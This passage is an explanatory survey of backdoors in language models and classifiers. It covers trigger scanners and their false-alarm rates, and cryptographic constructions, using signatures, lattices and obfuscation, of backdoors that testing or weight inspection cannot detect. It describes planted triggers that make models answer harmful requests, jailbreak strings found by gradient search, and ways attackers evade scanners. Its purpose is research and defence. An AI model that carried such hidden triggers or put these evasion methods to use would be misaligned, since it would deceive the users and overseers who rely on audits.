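Other researchers have tried this method, or the idea behind it, on backdoors without a fixed trigger string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test used one sampling setting, while Microsoft used 510, but one in 512 is still far below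 42%.

When the trigger is a situation rather than a string, defenders may have to search for it inside the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. They looked for internal changes that produce this behaviour, then tried to work out which kind of input would cause those changes. The approach identified triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

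### Trying every word

A more direct method is to try candidate triggers one after another. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this method on about 800 backdoored language models that they built, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In their tests, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model.

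The method takes about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserts each into about 150 test prompts, and ranks the tokens by how often the bad behaviour follows. The researchers added the planted trigger to the list themselves, so the experiment measures whether a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, not whether a defender would think of trying it. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Scanning for single tokens takes about 3.6 million responses, and trying every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

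They also tested a faster method that uses gradients to guide the search for strings that cause the bad behaviour. It never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, it kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that bypass a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Jailbreaks also made the token list less useful. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the planted trigger ranked first and made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median compliance rate for all other tokens was 53%. In a smaller model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's rank is uninformative in a model like that. Hughes and colleagues suggest that being so easy to jailbreak is a warning sign, though a badly made clean model could have the same problem.

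One proposed way to separate triggers from jailbreaks uses a measurement inside the model. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusing a request. The matrix ∂²B/∂θ∂x describes how a small change in the input x alters the effect of the weights θ on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is high when the model refuses in the normal way. A planted trigger bypasses this mechanism, so σ₁ falls. The test kept only tokens that worked at least 30% of the time and reduced σ₁ to 80% or less of its normal value. This removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

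Tampering sometimes changed scores on ordinary tests too. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on three other tests hardly changed. But the researchers measured these changes against a clean model trained the same way, and the defender in their scenario doesn't have one.

A trigger may also be broader than the attacker intended. One model learned a backdoor from various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it up to 97% of the time. A scanner could find such a backdoor by trying a few examples of each topic, if it tried the right topics.

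### Comparing a model with its base

Many companies fine-tune a published language model, called the base model. An inspector who can query both versions can look for what the fine-tuning changed. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to find poisoning that activates whenever a user requests a certain kind of task. For example, a model might name a particular animal whenever someone asks it for a short verse. The request itself is the trigger, so there is no secret string for a scanner to recover.

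They first confirmed that Microsoft's scanner misses such models, flagging none of 18. It flagged two of four models with explicit trigger strings, and in those two the trigger appeared in more than half of the extracted texts.

Their own method works in two stages and needs only black-box access, as long as the inspector can see the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. It starts with a list of 141 tasks, such as writing dialogue or summarising a text. For each task, it measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities p and q are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

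JS(p, q) = ½·KL(p, m) + ½·KL(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p, m) = Σ p·ln(p/m).

This measure is 0 when the two models' token probabilities are identical and ln 2, or 0.69, when they have no possible token in common. If one model gives the only two possible tokens 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each, it is 0.10. The three tasks with the highest averages go on to the next stage.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes these probabilities too, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The second stage therefore collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the base model's.

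The main test used 108 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method flagged 57 of the models (53%) and identified the right task for 56. But only 53 of the attacks had worked well, meaning that the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of answers, and the method identified the right task for 45 of these. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

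#### Why the base model matters

Sun and colleagues also ran the second stage without comparing the model to its base model, so any recurring phrase could get a model flagged. This version flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. Answers to the same kind of request naturally share some words, and without the base model the scanner can't distinguish these from words the attacker planted.

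The two figures don't come from quite the same test. For each poisoned model, the researchers told the scanner which task to examine. For the clean models, they examined 430 tasks, about 14 per model, and 96 of them (22%) raised an alarm. If the alarms were independent, a clean model would pass all 14 tests only about 3% of the time, since 0.78¹⁴ ≈ 0.03. A scanner that runs many tests and flags a model if any of them raises an alarm will flag nearly every model, even if each test is fairly accurate.

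The same thing happened when the full method skipped the first stage and examined all 141 tasks. It flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, and it named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones because other tasks often scored higher. In the same run, it named the right task for 55 of them when it used the shortlist.

White-box access helped less than one might expect. The first stage ranked the right task in its top three for 73 models, while comparing the two models' internal states did so for 25 or 29, depending on which states the researchers used. Internal comparisons succeeded on all 108 models only when the inspector also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks. Even then, the measure that ranked the poisoned task first also ranked it first in clean models trained on that task.

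The method can miss backdoors. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, it classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. It missed two successful attacks because the planted word was "Birds", which the base model also uses in its verses. An attacker can also evade it by varying the wording. One attack that rotated among five names for the same thing still worked more than 60% of the time, but no single name appeared often enough to be flagged.

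An attacker could also train the model to stay close to its base model on all inputs without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried this on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, which the training ruined. Backdoors that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this training. They did not measure how well scanners find the models that kept their backdoors.

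### What the test results imply in use

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false-positive rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹³. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 21%. The researchers would have needed 299 clean models with no false alarms to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

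The detection rate is also uncertain. Finding 36 of 41 is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 96%. The real uncertainty is much greater, because that range assumes the 41 models are a random sample of the backdoors a buyer might encounter, and they all carry the same one.

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and the scanner has a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 1%, only about 8% of alarms are real (0.88 / (0.88 + 9.99)). The table gives this share for other cases at the same detection rate.

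| False-positive rate | 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored | 1 model in 10 is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99% |

Someone who scans every model in a public collection is probably in the left-hand column, or worse off. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attacks in models from public repositories. A bank that has other reasons to distrust Snoogle may be closer to the right-hand column.

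False alarms are easier to deal with when the scanner outputs a suspected trigger, because an engineer can insert the string into fresh prompts and see within minutes whether the model misbehaves. This test rules out alarms caused by chance similarities between answers, but not those caused by jailbreaks or natural trojans, which do change the model's behaviour. A weight-analysis scanner outputs only a score, so its false alarms are harder to dismiss.

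### What a passed scan shows

The same arithmetic applies to a model that passes. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that Snoogle planted a backdoor, and the scanner has the 88% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate from before. If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.891), or about 1.3%. That is a useful reduction, but it depends on the 88% detection rate holding for the kind of backdoor Snoogle would have planted.

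Now suppose the bank thinks that Snoogle, if dishonest, is equally likely to have used a backdoor of the tested kind or one that the scanner never finds. The overall detection rate is then 44%, and a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about 6%. If Snoogle knows which scanner the bank uses, it can choose the second kind every time, and the bank learns almost nothing from a pass. A buyer can make evasion harder by running several scanners that rely on different signs, or by not revealing which ones it uses. Neither helps against a backdoor that leaves none of those signs.

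A pass is therefore evidence against the kinds of backdoor that researchers have tested the scanner on, in models similar to those they used. For Microsoft's scanner, that mainly means backdoors in which a fixed string triggers a fixed output. Scanning can stop careless or old-fashioned attacks, which may well be the most likely kind for someone who downloads a popular model from a public site.

A scan also reveals little about the system in which the model will run. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger can depend on an AI agent's tools, permissions and stored memory, which are absent when somebody scans the model alone. A dormant instruction can also enter an agent's memory or one of its plug-ins after the scan without changing the model's weights. Conversely, a backdoored model with no network connection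 cannot send data anywhere. The access the owner gives the model can therefore matter as much as the scan result.

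## Backdoors that testing a model's answers cannot reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no feasible amount of testing distinguishes the backdoored model from the original. A buyer who can only query the model therefore cannot rule out such a backdoor, even with a better scanner. The construction uses digital signatures, which also let a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer.

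### The definition

Let Train be the training algorithm that the bank ordered. It takes samples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h, which answers 1 ("approve") or −1 ("refuse"). A backdoor for Train is a pair of algorithms:

- Backdoor takes the same kind of samples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the backdoor key bk.
- Activate takes an input x and the key. It returns an input x′ that differs from x by at most a fixed amount γ and gets the opposite answer, so h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

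The trigger need not be a fixed pattern, because Activate can compute a different change for each input.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector A has a negligible distinguishing advantage:

Pr[A flags h̃] − Pr[A flags h] ≤ negl(n).

Here A has only black-box access. Snoogle chooses the security parameter n, which sets the length of its keys. "Efficient" means that A runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. This also limits the number of queries, since each takes at least one step. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the advantage eventually falls below each of the fractions 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, as 2⁻ⁿ does.

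At n = 128, an inspector allowed n³ steps can take about 2 million, while there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys. Doubling n gives the inspector eight times as many steps but squares the number of keys. The definition describes only this trend and provides no guarantee at any particular n, so assessing a specific case also requires actual numbers.

### Guessing a 128-bit check

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simplified backdoor that uses no cryptography. Snoogle divides the numbers that make up an input into 128 groups and draws a secret pattern of 128 random bits. The altered classifier computes one bit from each group, recording whether an odd number of the group's numbers are non-negative. If all 128 bits match the pattern, the classifier gives the answer Snoogle wants. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. Changing the sign of one number flips its group's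 bit, so Snoogle can make any input match by changing at most 128 numbers, plus one that encodes the desired answer.

An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so an inspector who sends a billion queries a second will send 3.2 × 10¹⁸ of them. The chance that any of them matches is at most

3.2 × 10¹⁸ × 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

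Choosing the queries cleverly does not help. Until one matches, every answer is the original classifier's, and the inspector learns only that the patterns tried so far are wrong. Faster computers help only if they can send more queries. Shorter checks are much weaker:

| Length of the check | Possible patterns | Chance of a match in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | certain, within about 18 minutes |
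| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.0003% |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸% |

Ordinary testing works well when triggers are merely uncommon. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if one test input in 1,000 carries the trigger, 2,996 random inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. By the same formula, the 128-bit check would require about 10³⁹ inputs.

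But anyone who reads the classifier's description or studies enough doctored inputs can find the simplified backdoor's pattern. They could then use the backdoor themselves or sell "profile-cleaning" in competition with Snoogle.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme lets anyone check who approved a message without being able to approve messages themselves. It has three algorithms:

- Gen produces two matching keys, a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
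- Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ, a string of bits, for a message m.
- Verify uses vk to accept or reject the pair (m, σ).

A phone maker, for example, can keep sk in a vault and put vk in every phone. The phone then installs an update only if Verify accepts the update's signature. The official US standard, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), describes signatures as a way to authenticate the signer and detect unauthorised changes to data. Unlike a handwritten signature, σ depends on the whole message, so Verify rejects it if someone copies it onto a different message.

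The security requirement is called unforgeability. A forger receives vk and may ask for signatures on many messages of their choice. They win if they then produce a valid message-signature pair that they were not given. In a secure scheme, every polynomial-time forger wins with only negligible probability. Goldwasser and colleagues use the strong version, in which a new signature on an old message also counts as a win.

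Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem.

### The signature-based backdoor

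Snoogle starts with an honestly trained classifier h and generates a pair of keys. It treats each input as three parts (w, y, σ), where w is most of the input, y is one bit and σ is as long as a signature. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The verification key is part of the classifier, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the last part. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature.

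Queries cannot reveal the backdoor because an inspector who could detect it that way could also be used to forge signatures. The two classifiers give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature, so an inspector who can distinguish them must, with more than negligible probability, submit an input that has one. A forger could run this inspector, answer its queries with h, and check each query using vk. The first query that passes contains a forged signature, made without the signing key. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, this almost never happens, so the inspector's advantage is negligible.

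According to the theorem, if one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable (explained below). Bogdanov and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption. All cryptographic protocols depend on these functions, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, so the backdoor is possible if any cryptography is.

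A break in one signature scheme would not refute the theorem, because Snoogle could switch to another. Such a break is a practical concern, since Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a US government statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. But an inspector limited to queries would gain little from it, because the verification key is inside the model. The 128-bit check defeats this inspector without any assumption. The signatures add protection against people who have seen the backdoor in use or have read the model's code.

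### Doctored inputs do not help anyone make new ones

If the bank catches 1,000 doctored applications, it knows that something is wrong, but it cannot use them to doctor another application. Each signature covers the rest of its application, so it does not work when copied onto a different one.

The formal version of this property, non-replicability, compares two adversaries who both have the full description of h̃. One can also submit inputs of its choice to Activate and receive doctored versions. Each adversary tries to produce two nearby inputs with different answers, and the one with access to Activate may not use any doctored input it received. The backdoor is non-replicable if that access raises the chance of success by only a negligible amount. The comparison is necessary because h may have ordinary adversarial examples, which an adversary could find without Activate.

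The proof shows that an adversary can imitate Activate instead of using it. They generate their own pair of keys, put their own verification key into h̃, and doctor as many inputs as they like. If the doctored inputs helped them produce a new input with a valid signature, they would have forged that signature. Any other success must come from a weakness that h already had.

This protects Snoogle's business, because customers can't resell what they bought. It also means the backdoor gives other criminals no new way to attack the bank.

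### Benchmarks, red-teaming and robustness certificates

The theorem covers every test based only on a model's answers, because any such test meets the definition of an inspector. The two classifiers can't get noticeably different scores on a benchmark, even if the bank keeps the questions secret. Red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave, fails to tell them apart for the same reason. Such tests still find ordinary faults, which the backdoored classifier shares with the original.

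*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) notes that finitely many queries can't guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions. The theorem goes further and describes a specific model on which all efficient query-based tests fail. Part of the result also holds for inspectors who have the weights. They may see that the model checks signatures, but they can't find an input on which h̃ and h differ. Trigger inversion therefore can't recover a working trigger from this model, however good the search method is.

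Backdoors can also make certificates of robustness false. Such a certificate guarantees that no change below a stated size will flip the classifier's answer. Suppose a training algorithm produces only classifiers that meet this guarantee, and a signature fits within the stated size. Snoogle can then backdoor one of these classifiers so that every input has a nearby input with the opposite answer. A certifier that relies on queries and approves 99% of the honest classifiers will also wrongly approve almost exactly 99% of the backdoored ones. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this argument applies to any robust training algorithm, including future ones.

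A false certificate of this kind is misleading only about attacks by people who hold the key. If the original classifier has no adversarial examples, nobody without the key can find one in the backdoored version. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that change the classifier before certifying it, such as by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the input.

Signatures can also require much smaller changes to an input than ordinary adversarial examples do. *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), considers a classifier whose inputs are d random bits. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, almost every input can be turned into one it gets wrong by changing at most a small multiple of √d bits. For million-bit inputs, the notes' formula gives a limit of about 3,000 changes for 99% of inputs. A 512-bit signature needs at most 513 changes and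 works on every input.

### Why poisoned data may not be enough

Snoogle builds the signature check directly into the model. An outsider who can only poison the training data would have to make the model learn this check from examples, and the theorem doesn't show that this is possible. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that filters such as spectral signatures would expose backdoors planted by poisoning.

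*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned labels can't install a trigger rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. If training on labelled examples installs a trigger rule, the trained model can distinguish triggers from other inputs, so the training algorithm has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same algorithm and learn it too.

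Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply the numbers by 16 secret weights, add the results, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the results on new lists were as follows (guessing scores 50%):

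| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly under the hard rule, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

These results concern reconstructing a trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, and a tester limited to queries may never find one. A long random trigger phrase planted by poisoning might well escape all testing in practice, but there is no proof of this, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models sometimes respond to only a fragment of their trigger.

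### Fitting a signature into an input

The construction also needs inputs longer than a signature. Signatures in Ed25519, a common scheme, are 512 bits long, or 155 decimal digits, which is more than the bank's form can hold. If Snoogle used only the last two digits of the loan amount, an inspector could take one refused application, try all 100 endings and find the backdoor. Photographs and long documents have far more room for a signature.

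Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where the change is invisible. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on two standard image datasets.

| Pictures | Unaltered | Signature in the wrong place | Valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
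| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

A single misplaced pixel was enough to keep the backdoor from activating. Ed25519 signatures fit into CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 pixel values, but the signatures of Dilithium2, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, did not because they take up about 19,000 bits.

The experiment confirms that the mechanism works on real classifiers. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because Ngo and colleagues did not test any detectors. Accuracy on inputs without a valid signature was bound to stay the same, since a separate program checks the signature and does not change the network.

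The implementation also has two weaknesses that the theorem doesn't cover. First, extracting and checking a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times longer than an ordinary prediction by the smallest network. The program has to do this for every picture, so a buyer who timed the answers might notice. Second, the signed message contains only a text chosen by the attacker and the picture's correct label, so anyone who obtained one doctored picture could copy its hidden bits onto another. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this by signing the rest of the input.

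### What reading the model reveals

Anyone who opened Ngo and colleagues' system would see the signature-checking program next to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide theirs either, but they show that a few network layers can check the signatures instead. With certain signature schemes, the backdoored version of a network of depth d needs a depth of only 4 or d, whichever is greater. They think the resulting network might look fairly natural, but they do not prove that it would pass inspection. One of the four researchers, Or Zamir, told Quanta Magazine that future methods for scrambling programs might give a dishonest trainer plausible deniability, even if the code still looked suspicious.

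A bank that receives the weights could therefore reject the classifier because it contains an unexplained signature check, even without finding a working trigger. If Snoogle runs the classifier on its own computers and sells only the answers, the bank has no weights to inspect.

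## Backdoors that reading a model's weights cannot reveal

To hide a backdoor from a bank that reads the weights, the trainer has to make the weights look honestly trained. Four research groups have published ways to do this for particular kinds of model, with proofs. Each proof shows that an inspector can hardly tell the backdoored models from a reference, meaning the models that some honest procedure would have produced. The result matters in practice only if someone would actually use that procedure.

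### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues start from random Fourier features, an established method for training simple classifiers. The network has one hidden layer of m units. Unit i has a list of random weights gᵢ, one for each of the d inputs, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It also has a random number bᵢ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. For an input x, the classifier returns the sign of

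Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ·x means multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results.

Snoogle follows this recipe but draws gᵢ differently. It first chooses a secret list of numbers, ω, most of them zero. It then draws each gᵢ from a distribution in which gᵢ·ω almost always lies very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To change the classifier's answer on x, Snoogle submits x + ω. This adds a whole number of turns plus half a turn to the angle inside each cosine, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, a unit with gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.1 outputs cos(36°) = 0.81 on x. If gᵢ·ω = 3.5, it outputs cos(216°) = −0.81 on x + ω. Because all the units change sign together, their sum does too, and the classifier's answer changes from "refuse" to "approve".

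The theorem holds for any data distribution. If certain lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time inspector can tell a backdoored model from a clean one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers that Snoogle used. The trigger changes only about d^ε of the d inputs, for any ε above 0 that Snoogle chooses. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.5, it changes about 100.

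A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors. Finding the grid point nearest to the origin, other than the origin itself, is easy in two dimensions, but nobody has published an efficient method for finding even an approximately nearest point in every lattice with hundreds of dimensions. The backdoor relies on the difficulty of a related problem, continuous learning with errors, which is to determine whether bell-curve samples contain a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution to this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors (points near the origin) in any lattice. A later proof removed the need for a quantum computer.

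To finish the proof, suppose an inspector could recognise Snoogle's classifiers. Anyone with samples of unknown type could then use them as the weights gᵢ, train the output weights in the usual way, and show the network to the inspector. The inspector's verdict would reveal whether the samples had the periodic pattern.

The usual way of checking outsourced training would miss this attack. The bank could demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and Snoogle could supply a valid one, because it did. To rule out the attack, the proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers, which a later section discusses.

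### Why spectral tests fail

A spectral test looks for a direction in which the weights vary more than expected. Along the secret direction, honest weights follow a smooth bell curve. Snoogle's weights follow the same curve cut into thin, evenly spaced bands, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". The banding moves some values slightly up and others slightly down, by at most about half the gap between bands. These shifts cancel almost perfectly, so the mean stays at 0 and the variance at 1, and a test that measures variance does not detect the backdoor.

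A test for bands would work if the inspector knew the secret direction. In any noticeably different direction, the other weights blur the bands into a smooth curve, so testing a nearby direction doesn't reveal that the right one is close. In hundreds of dimensions there are far too many directions to try. The backdoor is only computationally hidden, because an inspector with unlimited computing time could try them all.

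*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* reports a working version of the backdoor built with ordinary numerical software. The main test used 64 inputs, 10 of them in the secret key, and 1,200 units. Adding the key changed 86.9% of the classifier's answers, while adding a random fake key changed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance. With narrower bands, the real key worked more than 99% of the time. Six statistical tests, including one for directions with excess variance, found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one.

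However, none of the six tests was a serious attempt to find the key. According to the paper, sizes this small are not cryptographically meaningful. There are only about 1.5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose 10 inputs out of 64, so a determined search might find the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a version for networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs gᵢ·x when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The classifier approves an application if the average output exceeds a threshold. Snoogle gives the random weights extra variance along a secret direction that involves only a few inputs. Adding a vector in that direction to an application spreads out the values of gᵢ·x, and because the units output 0 for negative values, the average rises. If the values have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π), or 0.40 for σ = 1 and 0.80 for σ = 2. This backdoor can change a refusal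 to an approval but not the reverse.

This time the variance is higher in the secret direction, but random variation hides the difference. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, even random weights without a backdoor have some direction in which the measured variance is about 4 instead of 1, so a secret direction with a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out. An inspector who knew which 31 inputs the secret direction involved could examine those alone, but there are about 10⁵⁹ possible sets of 31 among the 1,000 inputs.

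Finding such a direction is the problem of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The evidence that it is hard comes from the planted clique problem. In that problem, each pair of people in a network of n are friends with probability ½, and then k of the people are secretly all made friends with one another. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can detect this change if k is well below √n, and a fast method for sparse PCA would provide one.

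### A backdoor that gives its owner no advantage

One weakness of the cosine backdoor is that its trigger is always the same list of numbers, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract the original from the altered version and add the difference to any other application. Another is that the theorem covers only networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training of that layer.

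The third is more damaging. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that someone without the key can efficiently compute stronger adversarial examples for this classifier than the backdoor provides. Snoogle therefore has no reason to plant the backdoor, because it could train a classifier without one, compute adversarial examples from the weights, and sell those to its customers.

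The undetectability theorem is still correct, but it shows only that a backdoor can be undetectable. To be useful to an attacker, a backdoor must also let its owner do something that nobody else can do efficiently. The signature-based backdoor meets this requirement, but an inspector with the weights can see the signature check.

### Obfuscated networks

One way to combine the two properties is to scramble the network so that nobody can recognise the signature check. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) does this with indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator O turns a program into another that gives the same outputs and is not much slower. It is an indistinguishability obfuscator if, for any two programs C₀ and C₁ of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell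 O(C₀) from O(C₁).

Meeting this definition does not by itself hide a backdoor, because a backdoored classifier and the original give different answers on triggered inputs and so compute different functions. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that obfuscating their signature-based backdoor would not be enough to make it undetectable to someone with the weights. In simplified form, the argument that gets around this problem has two steps.

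1. *Add a rule that never applies.* Take a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. Add this rule to the classifier: if G applied to certain bits of the input gives B, return whatever answer the input asks for. Here B is a random 256-bit string. There are 2¹²⁸ seeds and 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the chance that any seed gives B is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The new program almost certainly computes the same function as the original, and the two are indistinguishable after obfuscation.
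2. *Make the rule apply.* Replace B with G(s), where s is a secret seed. No efficient inspector can tell G(s) from a random string, so the obfuscated program still looks the same. But anyone who knows s can now activate the rule.

Adding a signature check to the rule makes the backdoor non-replicable, meaning that people cannot reuse the doctored inputs they have seen. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, any training method followed by obfuscation has a non-replicable backdoor that an efficient inspector with the weights cannot detect.

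The honest model is also obfuscated. In what Kalavasis and colleagues call the "honest obfuscated pipeline", a company trains a network, converts it into a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. They argue that honest companies have reason to do this, since readable weights can expose trade secrets and training data. The bank can avoid the problem by refusing to buy obfuscated classifiers. If Snoogle delivered one anyway, the bank would notice the obfuscation but could not tell whether the network contained a backdoor.

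In practice, the bank is unlikely to receive such a classifier. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical because the obfuscation is so inefficient, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own work purely theoretical.

### A deep network with a frozen first layer

The construction of Bogdanov and colleagues needs no obfuscation, covers networks with many layers and is statistically undetectable. The network must meet three conditions:

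- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a matrix A of random bell-curve numbers, which compresses them into m numbers. Training never changes A.
- The remaining layers, g, roughly preserve distances. For any u and v, the distance between g(u) and g(v) is at least α and at most β times the distance between u and v. The ratio β/α is the distortion.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values in a picture.

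This backdoor makes a large change to the input have almost no effect on the output, whereas the loan backdoor makes a small change flip the answer. The trainer holds a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For any input x, the network computes A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, so x and x + z produce nearly the same output. With n = 4,000, the two inputs are √4,000 ≈ 63 units apart, and the trainer can add multiples of z to move them further apart. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such collisions to cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems.

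They define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest output distance that any efficient outsider can achieve between two different inputs, divided by the largest that the owner gets when using z. Anything above 1 is a real advantage. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives

total variation distance ≈ √(m/n), strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · distortion).

For n = 4,000 and m = 100, the distance is √0.025 ≈ 0.16, so an inspector of a single network would have an advantage of at most about 0.16. If half of all networks were backdoored, the inspector would be wrong at least 42% of the time. The strength is 2⁴⁰/√400,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁹, divided by the distortion. These figures are rough, and restoring one logarithmic factor would raise the distance to about 0.30.

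#### Why the weights look honest

The trainer first chooses a list z, then draws A at random from the matrices for which Az is tiny. A typical honest matrix also has such lists, except that nobody knows them, so the existence of one does not reveal the backdoor. Let N(A) be the number of such lists for A. The probability that the trainer draws A is A's honest probability multiplied by N(A) and divided by the average of N, so the trainer is more likely to draw a matrix that has many of them.

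If every matrix had the same number of suitable lists, the two distributions would be identical. Suppose instead that there were three matrices, equally likely under honest training, with 9, 10 and 11 suitable lists. Their probabilities under tampering would be 0.300, 0.333 and 0.367, and the total variation distance would be only 0.033. Most of the proof shows that N(A) varies little when m is much smaller than n.

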